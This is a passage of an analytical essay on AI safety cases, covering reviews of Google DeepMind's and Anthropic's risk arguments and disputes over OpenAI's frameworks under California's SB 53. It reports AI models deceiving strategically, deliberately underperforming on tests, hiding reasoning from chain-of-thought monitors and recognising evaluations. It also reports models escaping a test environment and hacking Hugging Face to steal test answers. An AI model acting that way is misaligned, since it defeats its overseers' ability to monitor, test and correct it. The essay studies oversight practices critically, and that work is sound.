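The second route to the conclusion is a weaker backup than it appears, because both routes depend on the same kind of test and a model that deliberately did badly would fail both sets. Google DeepMind listed this possibility among the defeaters, or ways its argument could fail, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out. They recommended changing the second step to require that the model lack both abilities.

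The reviewers' first counter-case collects these objections to the tests and adds a far more demanding one. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which tests of behaviour alone cannot do. Every safety case that relies on such tests would fail this standard, so the objection reveals little about this one in particular. The second counter-case, on human oversight, uses the developer's own results more effectively. In one of the stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35 to 56 per cent of cases, which is a problem for an argument that depends on people noticing.

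### From one version to the next

In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation that builds and updates it. Test results for one version are not guaranteed to hold for the next unless the developer controls and checks what has changed.

Google openly assumes that test results for one model carry over to later models. Its safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and Google sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. It calls this an approximate continuity assumption and refers readers to Shah and colleagues for a fuller discussion. Google says it also tests after exceptional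 jumps in capability.

In May 2025 Google applied the assumption to the updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported no new results for stealth or situational awareness, and inferred from the March version's results that the update was unlikely to reach the critical level. In cybersecurity, where the March version had crossed an alert threshold, the company repeated some of the tests. A published safety margin gives a reason for carrying over the good results and retesting after the bad ones, which could otherwise be a sign of motivated reasoning.

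The faster the abilities grow, the wider that margin has to be. The reviewers point out that developers are actively trying to increase some of them, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. Google could not measure growth from the previous generation, because it had improved the tests so much after Gemini 2.0 that the results were not comparable. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

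The next generation gave the assumption some support. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solves three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, and does not consistently improve on its predecessor. But the company had run these tests on "a similar earlier version" of the model, and applied the results to the final version because general capability tests had shown no material change. The invented company said nearly the same thing about model B. Google DeepMind does give a reason, but it remains unclear whether general capability tests would detect a change in stealth.

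### A research exercise or a reason to deploy?

The reviewers judged the argument as if it were meant to justify a deployment decision, which may not have been its purpose. After studying the framework and the model card, they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. The model card cites the paper, but the framework describes the company's whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the paper was research, its lack of a definition of severe harm or a full list of hazards matters much less.

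The reviewers also commend Google DeepMind for releasing its tests, and they find the paper unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on test results and some of its possible defeaters. They think the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to the company.

That is plausible, but they examined only one safety case, so the review can't establish whether this one is better or worse than others. No second team reviewed the same case by another method, so it is unclear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed or what the six reviewers missed. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias, which partly explains how many gaps they found. Bloomfield was also assessing the usefulness of a method he had helped to invent.

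A single review can still establish that a gap exists, and anyone can check this one by comparing the label in the diagram with the paragraph that explains it. The reviewers found the gap without seeing internal files, but only because Google DeepMind had set out its claims and named the evidence for each. They would have had far less to criticise if the company had published only its conclusion, and they worry that reviews like theirs could discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

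Google DeepMind used the premise again in November 2025, before the review appeared. It said it had argued that models need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm through sabotage, and it cited the paper by Phuong and colleagues. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The company was now using a premise it had put forward for discussion six months earlier to discount an unfavourable finding. In the same report, it described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and said it had attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk to these tests. It considered its tests of whether a model could automate AI research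 the more mature way to manage the risk.

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues tried to build on the argument. They imagined a robotics company that inherits Google DeepMind's safety case and wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. But a customer gets the model without Google's oversight. The researchers concluded that an argument that relies on this oversight is arguably about control of the model, not its inability to scheme. They also expect that genuine inability arguments will soon stop working for the most capable systems.

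They withdrew the oversight premise from the imaginary company's case because it included no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with the claim that the company's checks would stop at least a set share of the harmful code changes that testers had planted, without raising more false alarms than the programmers could tolerate. They have no evidence for this claim yet, but a test could disprove it.

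## What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument had only the published version, but Anthropic has shown METR a good deal of confidential material. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low, but it was less satisfied with the arguments. In May 2026, for example, it judged the evidence in one report inadequate to establish a conclusion that METR itself accepted.

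### The pilot and its checklist

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the three general claims supporting that conclusion: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions.

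METR objected mainly to how Anthropic used the second claim. Anthropic's examples were tasks that take planning, such as sabotaging an experiment without leaving clear evidence. But it also used the claim to argue that the model could not be concealing bad motives or recognising safety tests without writing any of it down. METR answered that a model might learn to do either by something like instinct, and that a finding about complex tasks does not cover tasks this simple. Like the invented company, which applied a finding about model A to model B, Anthropic had applied a finding about hard tasks to easy ones. METR thought this made the report overconfident about the model's motives and about monitoring, but did not think its conclusion was wrong.

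METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions and learn not to write them down. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report.

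Readers of the published document could not have caught this, and Anthropic seems not to have known until somebody asked. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report in the meantime.

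In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found several supporting claims weak. It suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

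### A survey with a floor of 50 per cent

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic separately argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, meaning they scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines that survey closely.

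The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic wrote in the report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence would be true whether all 16 company researchers had put the chance at 1 per cent or at 45 per cent. Concluding from their answers that the risk is "very low" requires assuming that most of them had a figure near the bottom of the range in mind, which the survey gave them no way to record. METR rated this a significant issue and proposed adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

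Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. It had contacted the five, and explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had taken a more pessimistic view on reflection. It did not follow up with the others, so anyone who had misread the question in the reassuring direction would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic therefore held unwelcome answers to a different standard, whether or not it meant to. METR called this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them.

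One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the report implied that all 16 had agreed. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not say. The mistake is small, but METR could find it only through private correspondence.

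METR wrote a second version of the review for the corrected report it expected Anthropic to publish. That version omits the miscount and a smaller complaint about wording. The survey question was about "modest" improvements, and the original report slightly overstated the result by leaving out that word.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research, a level at which Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted that staff could estimate the best possible performance of a model they had barely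 used. The 16 may have been right about Opus 4.6, but their answers, as collected, were weak evidence either way.

### Two steps without an argument

The survey asked only about AI research, but the conclusion covered every field. Anthropic justified this by calling AI research its "early proxy" for the rest, meaning that if AI cannot yet automate AI research, it cannot yet automate other work, such as developing biological weapons. METR thought this was likely correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields, or run trials to measure how much the models help people working in them. METR did not examine the assumption in depth because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, so its review did not establish whether the assumption was sound.

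The second step was from "cannot fully automate research" to "the risk is low for the time being". METR offered a counterexample in which AI systems do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only choose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously and bring on the dangers that Anthropic was trying to rule out. METR listed five notable claims from the report. It agreed with four and marked itself "uncertain" about this one, which infers how dangerous the model is from what it cannot do.

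Anthropic stated both premises in a single passage and introduced them with "we believe", so they are not hidden in the way that "similar" is in the invented company's argument. A careful reader could find the premises in that passage, but not the reasons for them.

### Agreement on other grounds

METR still accepted the conclusion, but said it had relied substantially on evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical. Anthropic also had better evidence than it published, and in correspondence it gave METR benchmark results, an analysis of internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, all of which METR found meaningful.

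The record of public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic released the model and so could not have justified the release. There is also no such record for a model that a company uses only internally. Relying on the record also means assuming that somebody would have noticed and spoken up. That seems reasonable for the automation of a whole scientific field, which would be hard to miss. The assumption is weaker for covert sabotage, where METR had used the same kind of evidence in March.

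METR agreed with Anthropic about the model but concluded that the report had not made its case.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

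METR had read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

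The public sentence was consistent with the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain it was, so a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. Nothing Brinsa reports shows that anyone chose the wording to mislead. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission well either, since Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review in November but let the private wording appear.

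The number two matters because it is in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold that took effect in July 2026. (She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in its assessment.) The threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
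- It is plausible that AI's automation of research is the cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold directly addresses acceleration, which METR argued in May would be missed by a test for full automation. But "twice as fast" can refer to several quantities. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased the August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas the threshold compares progress in capabilities with progress in an earlier period.

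Cotra's arithmetic shows how far apart such figures can be. She treats a model's capability as the product of computing power and better methods, so their growth rates add. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and methods supplied a share *s* of the original growth, methods must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches her range. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the overall speed-up are uncertain. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. Labour therefore has to speed up by the square of the figure, or 4 to 9 times, and by perhaps 10 once good ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated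 the polls as very loose evidence, but on Cotra's assumptions, the same company could in the same month have both a speed-up of roughly 2 in overall progress and one of roughly 12 in its staff's work.

On 5 November METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. By Brinsa's account, 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

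The choice of models also matters within Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. But Anthropic may have progressed slowly for a period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for this estimate.

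METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, applies these findings to the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That week Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

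The July wording covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. If a company estimates that AI currently speeds up its research by just under a factor of 2 and expects the speedup to grow, "not yet by a factor of 2" is not enough to determine whether it has met the threshold.

### Earlier models, and a review by Claude

In August Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. The first of four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in these ones.

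This is a carry-over claim, and the company states it openly. Long use probably would have exposed some kinds of misalignment in the earlier models. But the claim concerns misalignment that nobody has noticed, and if people can overlook it in a new model, they may have overlooked it in the old ones. The claim also depends on the new models resembling the old ones in whatever produces good behaviour. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which is a reason to doubt this step.

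The other three supports are experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. According to Anthropic, each of the four establishes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of hidden misalignment started at 20 per cent and that each support alone would halve the odds. The chance falls to about 1.5 per cent if the four are independent, but only to 11 per cent if they all repeat the same information. A model that can tell when it is being tested would undermine more than one support at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this ability may be more common than it believes. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the company for conceding objections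 at several points without changing its conclusions.

The report also includes about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". This could be useful, because a model can read 186 pages quickly and may well spot a missing step. But if Claude were misaligned and wanted to hide it, it would have at least as much reason to endorse the assessment as an aligned model would, so by Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure an endorsement is almost worthless as evidence. A specific objection would be more useful, because people can check it without trusting Claude.

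Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

In August Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. One of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from already known types of chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on such weapons. Even if it had, it would probably not have discovered the gap by reading the argument and asking for missing steps, because finding a broken filter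 requires testing it.

### Who decides what readers learn

| METR's work | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's rights over the text | How Anthropic used them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, answers to a checklist, one staff interview aimed at checking them | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Supplementary document, written exchanges with staff | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing |
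| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Review and editing | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing; its feedback led to minor changes |
| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Internal data on released and unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

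METR's early process would probably not have stopped a developer from deliberately misleading it. In the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training, and one interview is a weak check on a whole checklist. The correction about the chain of thought depended on Anthropic investigating in good faith and reporting an unfavorable result.

In the earlier inequality, inside access raises *p*, the chance that somebody detects an undeclared premise. A veto can still keep *L* small, because the public may never hear what the reviewer found. But in the spring of 2026 Anthropic allowed METR to say throughout the review that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, outsiders would have known that something was missing, and the buyers in Grossman's model would have assumed the worst. METR's right to announce redactions similarly lets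 outsiders know when something has been withheld.

In November, that right had limits. METR could state that redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The reason is hard to dismiss, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help competitors do the same. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether Anthropic applied it too broadly.

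Anthropic had begun to widen access before that assessment came out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic explained that it cannot make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that six people received company hardware and a workspace, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which might be able to examine the "early proxy" premise that METR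 could not.

Gyges (2026) had already rejected the plan in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

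GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. METR's reviews have been slower. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its findings in May. It gave its verdict on the models of mid-July in November, when Anthropic's staff were already using newer ones.

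## Disputes over which rule applies to an AI release

METR reviewed arguments that Anthropic had agreed to write. Whether a developer has to write such an argument, or add a safeguard before release, often depends on how the model is classified, and the developer usually does the classifying itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI rates how much a new model could help with cyberattacks. A model rated "High" needs security controls and safeguards, while a model rated lower needs neither. If a model is rated "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what stronger safeguards would be enough. A mistaken premise about the category can prevent the review that might have caught the mistake, as with Anthropic's novelty trigger.

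### A law that holds companies to their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the largest developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophe means an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The law also forbids these developers to make misleading statements about whether they comply.

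O'Melveny, a law firm, adds that these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment in a transparency report. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law largely lets the company decide what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thinks this sets a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because a company can break it by omitting a particular safeguard it promised but can hardly do so if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Disputes under SB 53 are likely to depend on what a company meant by its own words, as both of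 the Midas Project's disputes with OpenAI do.

### How OpenAI read its own safeguard condition

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and the company did not appear to have put them in place.

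The rule is one row of a table. One cell describes the risks from a High model, and the next lists the safeguards that OpenAI requires. These include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition attached. The condition that OpenAI relies on is in the cell about risks. One of those risks is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other risk. This danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

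In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its safeguard requirement was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards were not required. It told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

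The reading that limits the cybersecurity safeguard to autonomous models has some support. The heading above the safeguards calls them "risk-specific", so each presumably addresses one of the risks beside it, and protection against misalignment is needed only for the risk of a model escaping control. But OpenAI wrote conditions into the list where it wanted them, such as "for external deployment", and it wrote none about autonomy. The safeguard would also add little if it applied only to autonomous models, because OpenAI's separate rule for long-range autonomy already requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category.

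*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, was written long before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It lists misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers, but adds "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents after the release and did not find them ambiguous. The critics' reading seems more natural to methodical readers of the table, but the "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the release.

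### The missing test for autonomy

OpenAI's reading also depends on a fact about the model, for which the company had less evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as the benchmark TerminalBench, and a spokesperson said that internal experts had confirmed the result.

OpenAI treated the two halves of its condition differently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, but it applied the label as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three tests and the company could not rule out the capability. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards, although its autonomy tests were weaker. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the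 condition.

The two halves also overlap. By OpenAI's definition, a model has long-range autonomy if it can act without direction for long enough to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. One way to qualify as High for cybersecurity is to automate attacks from end to end, and a model that did so would come close to being autonomous by definition. The other way is to automate the discovery of vulnerabilities, which needs less autonomy, but OpenAI could not rule out either.

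Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also provided some evidence. They observed the model still finding new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This shows persistence more than autonomy, since the testers were specialists who may have guided the work. The Midas Project itself argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. That is weaker evidence, because a model can lead a benchmark without crossing any particular threshold.

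OpenAI disclosed that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The company wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. Its compliance therefore depended on the premise that it did not have to write such a report.

If the critics read the table correctly, that premise meets two of the three tests for an undeclared new assumption, since the conclusion depends on it and the rule does not contain it. OpenAI declared the premise, but presented it as the original meaning of an old rule. Anthropic had described an ambiguity in its own policy similarly in 2024. Only OpenAI's internal records could show what its staff understood the rule to mean when they wrote it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

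The autonomy question came back in July, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that they reportedly operated independently for days. Models like these would seem to need the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. But the hack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February. Inferring that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous because GPT-5.6 was would be a carry-over claim in reverse, from a later model to an earlier one.

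The hack also started an argument about the Critical category. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July models but conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. Under the definition's alternative test, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a general goal, which leaves a dispute over what counts as novel and hardened. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after its review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the framework.

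### One company with two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company designates it as its official framework under SB 53 and also uses it as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four kinds of risk and describes most of them in tiers from one to three.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was most concerned that there was no assessment of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

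OpenAI's promise is looser than the allegation suggests. The company commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviewing the tiers before accepting a risk, and publishing "details" of its assessments when it launches a model. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and its tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory".

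It is therefore hard to call a missing tier a broken promise, but failing to assess the risk would be more serious. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of risks including loss of control, and SB 53 separately requires a published summary of the catastrophic risk assessment. OpenAI may have made the assessment without publishing it, in which case the dispute is about how much detail the public summary needs.

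OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it shares its findings in system cards. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It had described the two documents the same way in May, before the dispute. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

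This answers the allegation only if an assessment under the older framework can stand in for one under the newer framework. For some risks it can:

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Three tiers, the top one nearly identical to Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Three tiers, the top one nearly identical to Critical |
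| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control in general | No rating, though OpenAI studies some related abilities | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | No rating | No tiers yet |

A reader who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in the top tier, but there is no way to work out its tier for loss of control, which many readers would have wanted to know after the July hack. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when acting as an agent. But Sol was one of the two models that hacked Hugging Face, and Astra could be safer than Sol and still belong in any tier.

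OpenAI has a good reason to keep separate frameworks, because California's law covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the law starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Yet OpenAI took the upper capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks almost unchanged from the Preparedness Framework, and does not explain why thresholds chosen for the larger harms should also serve for the smaller ones.

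The premise may well hold in biology, since a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen could contribute to 50 deaths or 5,000. It is more doubtful for cyberattacks. An attack that causes $1 billion in damage presumably takes less skill than one that causes $300 billion, so a model could be dangerous by California's definition while still in the lowest tier. This premise is closer to an undeclared new assumption than anything in the Midas Project's reported complaints.

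Having two frameworks may also affect which of OpenAI's promises California can enforce. The February dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. The document OpenAI has designated as its SB 53 framework since May contains neither the safeguard at issue then nor the pledge to halt development of a Critical model. If the duty to follow its framework under SB 53 covers only the designated document, OpenAI could break both promises without violating that duty, although misleading the public about them might still be an offence. Nothing in either document suggests that OpenAI separated the two frameworks for this purpose, and no court has ruled on the question.

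### Rewriting a rule and rereading it

Companies can also change their rules openly. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on an outside review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The significance of such a finding depends on what the reviewers count as weakening. Dropping a promise usually weakens a company's framework, but replacing a threshold may make it stricter, as arguably happened when Anthropic began to measure acceleration instead of full automation.

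Comparing old and new versions of a rule won't show that a company has reinterpreted it unless the wording also changes. OpenAI's sentence about misalignment safeguards was the same before and after the February note. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to publish material updates to the framework, with their justification, within 30 days, and the company's legal staff oversee that process. A clarification like the one in February might not count as an update, because the company would say that the rule had always meant this.

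### When a new model counts as similar

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models, much as medical device regulators let manufacturers rely on equivalence to an older product. In applying the Code, OpenAI says it decides every six months whether to update the report justifying the risks of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code.

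OpenAI makes these judgements itself, at least initially. It does not mention asking an outsider to confirm that two models are similar, and says only that it "may" seek outside experts' input on its assessments. The rule does guard against gradual drift, because OpenAI compares the model's capabilities with those at the last update, so a series of small changes can add up to a material one. OpenAI also commits to updating the report if further training, new uses or a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

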